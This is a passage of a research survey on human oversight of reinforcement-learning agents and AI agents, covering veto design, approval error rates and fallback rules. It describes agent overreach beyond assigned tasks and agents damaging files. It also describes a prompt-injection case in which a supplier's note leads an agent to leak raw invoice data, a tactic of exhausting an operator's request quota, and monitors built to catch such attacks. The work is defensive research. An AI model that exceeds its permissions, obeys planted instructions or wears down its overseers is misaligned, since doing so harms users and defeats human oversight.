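A counterfactual explanation tests what drives the agent's choice. The system runs the policy on altered inputs to find what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) generate such explanations for a human "co-decider" who shares decisions with a reinforcement-learning agent. Their method searches for a small change to the input image that makes the agent choose a different action.

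In an ordinary neural network, that change is often faint noise that means nothing to a person. Woods and colleagues therefore add a training penalty on how sharply the network's outputs respond to its inputs, which makes the changes needed to flip an action larger and easier to recognise. In the Atari game Beamrider, the changes had to be 1.81 times as large for a network trained with the penalty as for one trained without it. The network with the penalty played almost as well, scoring 9,135 points to 9,274.

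In one scene from the game, the agent moves right to avoid an obstacle on its left. The method moves the obstacle to the right to produce an image that would make the agent go left, and removes it to produce one that would make the agent go straight. This is fair evidence that the agent moved right because of the obstacle.

A companion tool generates several images that have equivalent internal representations in the agent. The agent probably relies on anything that stays the same across all of them. In some scenes the background gridlines stayed in place, which suggests that the agent was relying on them even though they are decorative. The counterfactual search also changed the sector number on the screen to make the agent more likely to move left. A person could use such findings to decide when to distrust the agent, though probably not during a request.

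Woods and colleagues pick out the decisions worth this effort by showing a safety margin, which is the number of random actions in a row the agent could take before the expected loss passes a limit set by the user. Their earlier work estimated that checking the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins could prevent 47% of losses in the game. The case for these tools rests entirely on worked examples from Beamrider. No one has yet used them in a trial, and the designers intend them mainly for decisions that take hours or days.

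### Showing the agent's habits in advance

When an agent acts too fast to explain each decision, the operator can study its behavior beforehand. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) considers an operator who can take over from an agent for a fixed number of steps, at a fixed penalty. The operator first watches a few clips of the agent at work. In driving, most moments are uneventful, so the choice of clips matters.

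The team proposes three ways to score a set of clips. Two of them train Q-value estimators on the clips and check how uncertain or inaccurate the estimates are. The remaining score, the only one the team tried on takeover decisions, trains a classifier $f$ to predict the agent's actions from the clips in set $S$. It then measures how well $f$ predicts actions in other recordings, $\tilde{D}$:

$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde{D}} \log P_f(a \mid s)$$

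The idea is that clips that teach the classifier well should also teach a person well. There are too many possible sets of clips to check them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines the best sets found so far.

In the main study, 160 people watched five clips of a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy that only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer. People who had watched a high-scoring set of clips did better than those who watched a low-scoring set ($p = 0.02$), and they more often recognised the left lane as the problem.

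The comparison shows that the choice of clips matters, but every participant saw some, so it did not test whether clips are better than nothing. Participants also chose between two frozen scenes, which is easier than noticing trouble in a moving one. In a pilot study, participants tried to pick out the agent they had watched from among others. Those who had seen collisions tended to choose scenes with collisions, whatever the car's speed or lane changes. An operator trained this way might watch for crashes and miss other faults.

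Another weakness is that the score gives every recorded state equal weight. Menkes and colleagues themselves point out that odd lane changes on an empty road give a driver no reason to step in.

### Generating the alternatives

A request can also offer other actions. The obvious source is the agent's own Q-values, and Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use them to build a set-valued policy, which returns a set of good actions in each state instead of a single one. In its simplest form, it offers every action whose value is within a fraction $\zeta$ of the best:

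$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best possible policy, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$. If four actions have values of 10, 9.6, 9.1 and 4, then with $\zeta = 0.05$ the cutoff is 9.5 and the list has two actions. With $\zeta = 0.1$ the cutoff is 9 and the list has three.

This simple form has a flaw, because $Q^*$ assumes that every later choice will be the best one. An operator who gets a list at every step may pick the weakest option each time. If each of those picks cuts the chance of final success by 5%, ten in a row leave only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the original chance. Tang and colleagues fix this by assuming that the operator always takes the worst action on offer:

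$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

An action stays on the list only if its value under this assumption, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s)$. The operator's choices can then lose at most a fraction $\zeta$ of the optimal value from any state. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Without these conditions the equation may have no solution, although the method often worked in tests with small $\zeta$. If the optimal value is negative, the rule excludes even the best action. For example, with an optimal value of −10 and $\zeta = 0.1$, the cutoff is −9.

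With $\zeta = 0.05$, the policy learned from records of 20,940 sepsis patients gave more than one option in half of the states. Its value was 8% below that of the best single-action policy by one statistical estimate and 3% below by another. Such estimates from old records are unreliable, and Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the options made medical sense.

Many of the options were neighbouring doses of the same drug. Similar actions tend to have similar values, so a list chosen by value alone fills up with near-duplicates. For a car, the list might include steering angles of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 degrees when the operator wants to brake. A designer can avoid this by requiring each new option to differ by a minimum amount from those already listed.

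Options that the method values equally can also be very different treatments. For some patients, it rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment, perhaps because these patients were so ill that neither choice made much difference. Lists of options tended to be longer for healthier patients, for whom the choice mattered least.

The agent's errors affect which actions are listed and in what order. At the crossing, with $\zeta = 0.15$, the simple rule offers "go" (8.1) first and the right action, "wait" (7.3), second, and leaves out the detour (5.9). In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the display of ranked alternatives also showed how often other doctors had chosen each treatment. Some clinicians had a related worry that it would steer novices towards common mistakes.

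Lists can nonetheless improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn, the player chose a burning tile to extinguish from those that a trained agent rated highly. The system rescaled the agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and offered only tiles whose values were within about $\varepsilon$ of the highest. At the best setting, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, players did about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The gain over the agent is small, but it shows that people improved on the agent's choices even though the agent played much better than unaided people.

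Copying this design for a veto would be risky because players could not choose anything outside the list. At the crossing, the rescaled value of waiting is about 0.6, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the list would contain only "go". An operator who can see the forklift needs a way to reject the whole list.

### When the operator may say no

A refusal costs time and may lead to a worse action, so the best proposal depends partly on its chance of acceptance. If the operator accepts with probability $\rho$, a proposal is worth

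$$V = \rho\,V_{\text{accept}} + (1-\rho)\,V_{\text{reject}}$$

Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, build this into a planning model that separates what the agent proposes, how a person evaluates it and what happens next. In their example, a robot and its operator must choose one of three bridges. The robot proposes a bridge that is costly to cross but very likely to pay off later, and an accepted proposal is worth 132. If the operator refuses, they take a safe bridge worth 16.6. A robot acting alone would choose another bridge, worth 120. Proposing therefore beats full autonomy only if

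$$\rho \ge \frac{120 - 16.6}{132 - 16.6} \approx 0.90$$

At a 95% acceptance rate the proposal is worth about 126, and at 20% about 40. All these payoffs and acceptance rates are assumed, and no person took part. The example also applies a discount factor of 0.99 to the accepted outcome but 0.2, the simulated operator's short-sighted factor, to the refused one. Using 0.99 for both changes the threshold only slightly, to 0.89. But an operator with a discount factor of 0.2 would value the proposed bridge at 14.7 and the safe one at 16.6, and so would probably refuse the proposal.

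The 90% threshold also applies only where full autonomy is allowed. If the alternative is to let the operator choose alone, which yields 16.6, the proposal is worth making at any chance of acceptance. In the team's grid simulation, which used a formula in place of a human operator, giving advice produced better results than giving none in every reported case, even with acceptance near 50%. The best advice sometimes changed with the operator's attention. Above one bridge, the best advice was "left" when attention was low and "down" when it was high, because a more attentive simulated operator was more likely to accept "down" and better at carrying it out.

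A partly followed plan can be worse than no plan. In a small example from *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), a person's usual routine is worth 0.5 and the best policy 0.55. The best policy begins with a move into an unfamiliar state, where the person habitually chooses badly. Someone who follows each piece of advice half the time gets 0.275, and the advice helps only people who follow it more than 95% of the time. A veto can cause the same problem if the operator approves a robot's first step into the crossing and rejects the second.

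The remedy is to account for the chance of acceptance when planning advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) assigns an acceptance probability to each state-action pair and lets the system withhold advice that would add little. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) estimates from experience how often the person follows advice. Both treat acceptance as a characteristic of the person and plan around it, without assessing whether a refusal was correct.

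### What the operator can answer

The format of the answer limits what the agent can learn from it. The table compares six answers for a system with 25 possible actions, such as the AI Clinician.

| Answer | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The action is acceptable | Whether another is better |
| No | The action is unacceptable | Which of the other 24 the operator wants |
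| No, with a reason | What is wrong with the action | Which action the operator wants |
| Choice from a list of five | The operator prefers it to the other four | Whether an unlisted action is better |
| Edit | The action the operator wants | Whether the original was dangerous or only slightly off |
| Takeover | What the operator does over many steps | What the agent would have done in those steps |

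One way to compare these answers is by how much information they give, measured in bits. A yes or no gives one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the operator rejects only 2% of proposals, the average is 0.14 bits, because the agent could predict nearly every answer. A choice from five options gives up to 2.3 bits, and an edit that could produce any of the 25 actions gives up to 4.6. A takeover of 20 steps could in theory give 93 bits, but the real figure is much lower because each action usually resembles the one before.

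*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers some support for richer choices, finding that feedback was more useful when people compared robot behaviours in groups instead of pairs. Its user study had only ten participants, too few to claim statistical significance, and they compared behaviours for training, without the pressure of a live decision.

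The value of a reason is hard to measure in bits. "A forklift is coming" applies to every crossing with a forklift, and "wrong station" applies to every route to that station. After a bare "no", the agent has to guess which other situations the objection covers. The agent also needs inputs that match the reason, since a robot that cannot detect forklifts will learn little from being told that one is coming.

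People often want to edit the agent's proposed action. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their planned doses in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Half of Sivaraman and colleagues' 24 clinicians did what the team calls negotiating, which meant accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing an amount, or agreeing with a treatment but delaying it for a few hours. A yes-or-no button would have recorded these responses as acceptance or refusal. Editing has its own risk, because combining part of the agent's plan with part of the doctor's may produce a treatment that neither has evaluated. If the edited action is in the agent's action space, the system can at least show the action's Q-value before executing it.

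More detailed answers take longer to give, which matters when a robot arm is already moving. A system can accept a "no" immediately and ask for the reason or the preferred action once the arm has stopped. An operator who takes over answers by acting, but those actions don't show which of the agent's later proposals the operator would have accepted. To find that out, the system has to keep recording what the agent would have done at each step while the operator is in control.

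## How reliably people approve and reject

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the operator approves a harmful action (a missed hazard) and how often they veto an acceptable one (a false rejection). The worked example of the flagging threshold used rates of 20% for missed hazards and 10% for false rejections. In recent experiments, people rejected roughly 2% to 14% of acceptable actions but missed 24% to 61% of hazards. Most of these experiments used language-model agents, so the rates may differ for robots trained by reinforcement learning.

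### Error rates in experiments with people

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful actions looked innocent on their own. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the problem can be detected only from the file's history.

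Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

| What the request shows | Missed hazards | False rejections | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

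Better information more than halved missed hazards, but it doubled decision time and made people somewhat more likely to reject harmless actions. It is less certain that spelling out the consequence helps. After adjustment, doing so cut missed hazards by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

The extra time matters when hazards are rare. This example uses the invented costs from earlier, 100 for harm and 5 for a fallback, and assumes that a 16-second check costs 1 and a 33-second check about 2. If fewer than 3.3% of the flagged actions are harmful, no check is worthwhile. The short description is the better choice between 3.3% and about 4.5%, and the fullest display is better between 4.5% and about 8%. Above that, the system should take the fallback without asking.

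People also miss hazards when they have minutes to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent in a laboratory and decided when its work was ready to hand over. Some of its code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases (61%), and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in the programming language was associated with better detection, but experience with AI agents was not.

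### Pilots and management by consent

Aviation researchers studied approval well before these software agents existed. Under "management by consent", cockpit automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees, which is the approval rule. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict the pilot needed to notice before consenting.

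*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more than the pilot expects, does less, or does the task in an unexpected way.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel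 runway. Pilots often miss the deletion because they look only for the changes they expect. A veto system has the same weakness if the approval request leaves out an action's side effects.

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page containing evidence of one error still missed the error, which Olson attributes to a cluttered display full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice that the automation was doing something wrong, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

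*Teammates Instead of Tools* compares approval with objection in a study where people identified targets with the help of drones at four levels of autonomy. Performance was better, and stress and workload were lower, at the two higher levels, where the person either consented to the drone's choice or could veto it. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent. One participant disliked "just reviewing", and another wanted to confirm before the drone acted.

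### Why people miss hazards

Half the actions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, whereas a deployed agent might propose one harmful action in a hundred. This rarity makes the operator's job harder. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's finding that people detect less the longer they monitor, and the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms weaken the response to a real one.

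When harmful requests are rare, a warning sign is also less likely to mean that a request is harmful. Suppose a suspicious detail appears in 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, a request with that detail is harmful 89% of the time. If one in a hundred is harmful, the figure falls to about 7%. Even a fully alert operator will then approve the request if they reject only those that seem more likely to be harmful than harmless. But under the assumptions above about how bad each kind of error is, a veto is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. So operators need to know how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection, as well as the warning signs.

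Alertness may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some of the agent's code visibly failed its tests. Programmers caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence at best, because the second figure comes from six people and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure.

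Repeated harmless requests can turn approval into a habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best field evidence comes from developers reviewing code changes by AI agents in public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

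Approvals may have risen because the agents improved, and the study did not measure code quality over time. Yu and colleagues argue for habit because approvals rose most among reviewers whose comments fell most, but reviewers who find fewer faults also write fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out general leniency but is consistent with both habit and better agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found a change in behaviour but no decline in the language of the reviews. Approval in its data rose at a roughly constant rate, with no sudden point at which people stopped checking.

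*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, without which they could have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence. Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed a planning aid's risky routes when it had not accounted for where bad weather was heading. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested advice based partly on reinforcement learning with 47 people in a simulated chemical plant. The system improved performance and lowered workload, but the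 team warns that it may encourage over-reliance. The abstract reports increased awareness of the plant's state, while the introduction reports a possible reduction.

Telling operators to be suspicious may not help. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots did worse if they trusted air traffic control highly, but also if they trusted the automation little. Olson's explanation is that the pilots could not predict what the system would do, so they did not know what to check.

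An operator who has not been doing the task also lacks context. In the 757 experiment, some pilots had a system that loaded each clearance automatically. They knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a clearance to descend gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them started troubleshooting an autopilot that was working correctly. Olson also describes a China Airlines 747 that lost an engine at cruising altitude. The autopilot held the wings level with increasing force, and the crew could not easily see how much force it was applying. When they switched it off, they were not prepared for the control inputs needed for level flight, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

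### An experiment with three permission systems

These failures suggest settling some decisions in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. In the study, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

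One group approved or denied every action. For another, a language model had reviewed the 18 actions beforehand, allowing eight and escalating the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

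| | Approve everything | Automatic routing | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | About 2% (early sample) |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic routing, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests by about 40%, but they did not reliably save time overall once the time spent writing them was counted.

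Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left them to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions as each request came up. They approved 133 of these. "Allow" rules let through another 15, and "never" rules stopped 31. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful there, because every private-data action in the script was overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

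It is less clear why people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve or reject every action. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests from it, so the requests went disproportionately to more permissive people. That could inflate the 67%, but it can't explain the lower overall protection, because that measure also counts automatic blocks. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already done the checking, but the experiment did not collect their reasons.

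Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if it was harmless. One such action was calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of people allowed when they had to review every action. Without that call, people approved 32% of the overreach they were asked about when reviewing every action, 40% under automatic routing and 61% under user-written rules, so the ranking does not change. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited more people for the user-written rules group only. In the original random sample, the gap between user-written rules and reviewing every action was larger, at 25 points. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three systems, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence of how well a system protects them.

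### Testing the remedies

The usual advice is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Yan's automatic routing partly tests this advice. People in that group answered 44% fewer requests than those asked about every action, and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. They still approved slightly more overreach, 46% against 40%. Routing saved effort and blocked fewer necessary actions, but there is no sign that it made people more careful. However, the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up.

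A limit on requests per hour rests on the same idea, and the evidence for it here comes from simulated reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request and finds that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating fewer. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions an hour, ten of them harmful, and the 20 riskiest-looking ones include six of the ten. If the operator catches 80% of hazards when reviewing 20 actions but only 40% when reviewing all 100, they stop 4.8 hazards an hour with the shorter list and 4 with the full one. The result depends on how fast people tire, which a designer would have to measure. The system also needs a safe fallback for risky actions that arrive after the limit is reached. Otherwise an attacker could use up the operator's quota with harmless requests and then send a harmful one.

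Forced delays and required reasons both aim to make the operator think before approving. The programmers who caught hidden defects took nearly twice as long as those who missed them, but they chose to take that time and spent some of it fixing the code. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people were also faster with the best display than with the plain log. This suggests that operators need useful information to look at during the extra time, and that a forced delay on an uninformative request would do little. Time pressure did hurt the pilots' performance, so it is worth giving operators enough time when the task can wait. Many programmers made only generic checks, so a required reason should name specific evidence, such as "aisle clear on both cameras". Designers should require reasons for approvals too, because requiring them only for vetoes would make approval the easier choice.

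Planted test cases are harmless fakes that look like hazardous requests. The system must be unable to execute them even if the operator approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output, because a missed error is direct evidence that the operator's judgement has declined. Getting a useful estimate of how often an operator catches the fakes takes many requests. If an operator catches 20 of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to over 90%, and at one test per hundred requests, those 25 tests take 2,500 requests.

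Telling people what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results from the first three tasks before they began the next three, and detection of hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that increase, because the experiment had no comparison group that didn't see the results.

A second reviewer's errors are rarely independent of the first's. If they were, two people who each miss 40% of hazards would both miss only 16%. Olson cites research showing that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots share much the same picture of the situation. When either person can veto, false rejections also add up, from 6% for one reviewer to almost 12% for two.

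A second check that relies on different evidence should do better. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. This effect is much larger than that of any change to the request screen, but the test cases were of a kind the monitor's designers had anticipated.

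### When a less accurate operator still helps

A veto can help even when the agent is right more often than the operator, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the crossing 1,000 times and always proposes going, which would cause a collision 20 times. The robot is right 98% of the time. An operator who catches 16 of the 20 hazards and wrongly stops the robot 98 times is right only 90% of the time. But if each collision counts as a loss of 100 and each fallback as a loss of 5, the operator cuts the total loss from 2,000 to 970. Counting the operator's time as a loss of 1 per check cancels nearly all of that reduction, so the operator would do more good by checking only the blind corners.

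*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that even a person who performs worse than chance can be useful. In its simulated example, a physician treats a patient over many visits. The agent sees only the patient's corticosteroid level (a hormone measurement), while the physician also sees the patient's mood and whether they are rich or poor. The right treatment depends on all three. When the hormone level is low, giving the drug and withholding it look equally good to the agent, each with a 55% chance of a good result, because the cases where each works best cancel out.

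The physician sees the missing facts but draws the wrong conclusion every time, and gets a good result in only 25% of these cases. The physician's choice still depends on the kind of patient, so an agent that learns this pattern can do the opposite of what the physician intends and succeed 85% of the time. Over the whole simulation, the physician alone earned a total reward of 4,649. The agent earned 12,162 alone, about the same as choosing at random, and 19,650 when it could see the physician's intended treatment.

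Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the person's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it, since the agent can always ignore the information. They also prove that this access doesn't help if the person's decision depends only on things the agent can observe. So an operator who bases every decision on the robot's own camera feed adds nothing to an agent that already knows how the world works. This second result doesn't cover an agent with a faulty model, such as the robot that has never seen a forklift, because it might misjudge an image that a person would read correctly.

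The argument also requires the person and the agent to pursue the same outcome, and the person's way of deciding to stay stable enough for the agent to learn what each choice implies. Most importantly, the agent must make the final decision. If the physician could veto any treatment and impose the other one, the chance of success would fall from 55% to 25%. The result therefore supports consulting people, but it supports a veto only where the operator's judgement is good enough to use what they alone can see.

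Consulting the physician less often reduced the benefit roughly in proportion. The total reward was 13,023 when consultation was limited to 10% of the running time and 15,580 when it was limited to 50%. The physician's choice must also add information that the agent lacks. A veto system shows the operator the agent's proposal first, and an operator who simply accepts it gives the agent no new information.

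## Choosing what to do after a rejection

A veto rules out one action, but the machine still has to do something next. Without a good alternative, it may keep rolling, drop what it is holding or sit in a forklift's path. The designer has to choose a fallback rule in advance, and a poor one can cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent.

### Eight fallback rules

In the table, $\hat{a}$ is the rejected action, $b$ is the fallback action and $A_{\text{ok}}$ is the set of permitted actions in the current state.

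| Fallback | Rule | What the system needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Send no new command | Knowledge of what the machine does without one | The machine keeps moving, or falls |
| Fixed safe action | $b = a_{\text{safe}}$ | One action that is safe in every state | Circumstances make that action dangerous |
| Next-best action | $b = \arg\max_{a \neq \hat{a}} Q(s,a)$ | The agent's Q-values | The next action shares the hazard |
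| Nearest permitted action | $b = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{ok}}} \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert$ | The permitted set and a measure of distance | The edge of the permitted set is slightly wrong |
| Random permitted action | $b \sim \text{Uniform}(A_{\text{ok}})$ | The permitted set | The set wrongly includes a harmful action |
| Backup controller | $b = \pi_{\text{backup}}(s)$ | A second policy and the states in which it works | It takes control too late |
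| New plan | $b = \arg\max_{a \notin A_{\text{reason}}} Q(s,a)$ | The operator's reason and the set of actions it rules out, $A_{\text{reason}}$ | The system misreads the reason |
| Operator's action | $b = a_{\text{operator}}$ | A way to enter an action in time | The operator lacks time or context |

Doing nothing after a rejection can be unsafe, because its effect depends on how the machine treats a missing or zero command. A wheeled robot that takes speed commands stops at zero, while one that takes acceleration commands keeps rolling at its current speed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a benchmark with a simulated drone that goes into free fall at zero thrust, because only thrust opposes gravity.

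Using the operator's own action avoids guessing what they want, but that action can still be wrong, especially if they take over unprepared, as the China Airlines 747 crew did. If there is time, the system can run the same automatic checks on the operator's action as on the agent's.

### When the next-best action shares the hazard

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a loading bay at full speed (Q-value 10), cross it at half speed (9), go round by the main aisle (6) or stop (0). The operator sees a crane lowering a load into the bay and rejects the fast crossing. The next-best rule then picks the half-speed crossing, which also goes under the load. The agent's Q-values can't prevent this because they don't account for the crane.

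This kind of mistake is likely, because the runner-up is often a near-duplicate of the action that the operator has just rejected.

Let $q$ be the chance that the half-speed crossing is also hazardous, and let an accident have a value of −100. The crossing then has an expected value of $9(1-q) - 100q$, so it is better than stopping only if $q$ is below about 8%. Even an error-prone operator's veto can raise $q$ above that. Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful, and the operator rejects 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. About 30% of rejected actions are then harmful. If the half-speed crossing is hazardous whenever the fast one is, $q$ is also about 30%, and the crossing's expected value is about −23.

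If the operator gives "load overhead in the bay" as the reason for a rejection, the system can exclude both crossings and take the main aisle. This requires identifying which actions lead through the bay, which is easy for a planner that works with named zones but hard for a policy that outputs motor torques. If the operator gives no reason, it is safer for the system to stop and then propose the main aisle for review.

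### When the action is a number

Suppose the agent proposes 90% of the robot's maximum speed, but the permitted range is 0 to 50%. Choosing the nearest permitted action, which engineers call projection, gives 50%. A random choice from the range averages 25%, and a fail-safe that stops the robot gives 0%.

Projection loses the least speed, but any action it changes ends up on the edge of the range. If the floor is wet and the true limit is 0.48, projection exceeds it every time, a random choice exceeds it 4% of the time, and stopping never does. In experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that projected actions also tended to leave few permitted actions at the next step, and almost none after several unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the method still needed a fail-safe. They suggest aiming for a point slightly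 inside the edge.

Random choice makes more sense in training, where it leads the agent to try a wide range of permitted actions, than in deployment, where a robot that picked a new random speed at every step would move jerkily.

A larger problem with projection and random choice is that both need a permitted range, which a human veto doesn't supply. Rejecting a speed of 0.9 rules out only 0.9, so the nearest permitted speed could be 0.899. The operator would have to set a limit, such as half speed, or a program would have to compute one.

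### Shields and ranked proposals

A shield is a program that computes which actions are permitted. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a precise safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows and the agent responds. An algorithm finds the set $W$ of all states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does. The shield then applies a simple rule:

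$$a_t = \begin{cases} \hat{a}_t & \text{if } \hat{a}_t \text{ is certain to lead to a state in } W \\ a' & \text{otherwise, where } a' \text{ is an action that is certain to do so} \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Opening the valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres those three seconds could fill the tank. An operator watching the water level might see nothing wrong at 94 litres.

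The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks an arbitrary safe action from outside the list. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes both this approach and the use of a safe default action. At the loading bay, a shield with data on the crane would skip both crossings and choose the main aisle. It can do this because it tests every action on the list, whereas an operator who rejects the fast crossing has judged only that one.

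Alshiekh and colleagues tested ranking in a grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The robot learned the best path when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals, but settled on a worse path if it proposed only one action or was penalized. Ranking also let the robot update its estimates for up to four actions after a correction, compared with at least two without ranking, so some of the benefit may come from faster learning rather than better fallback actions.

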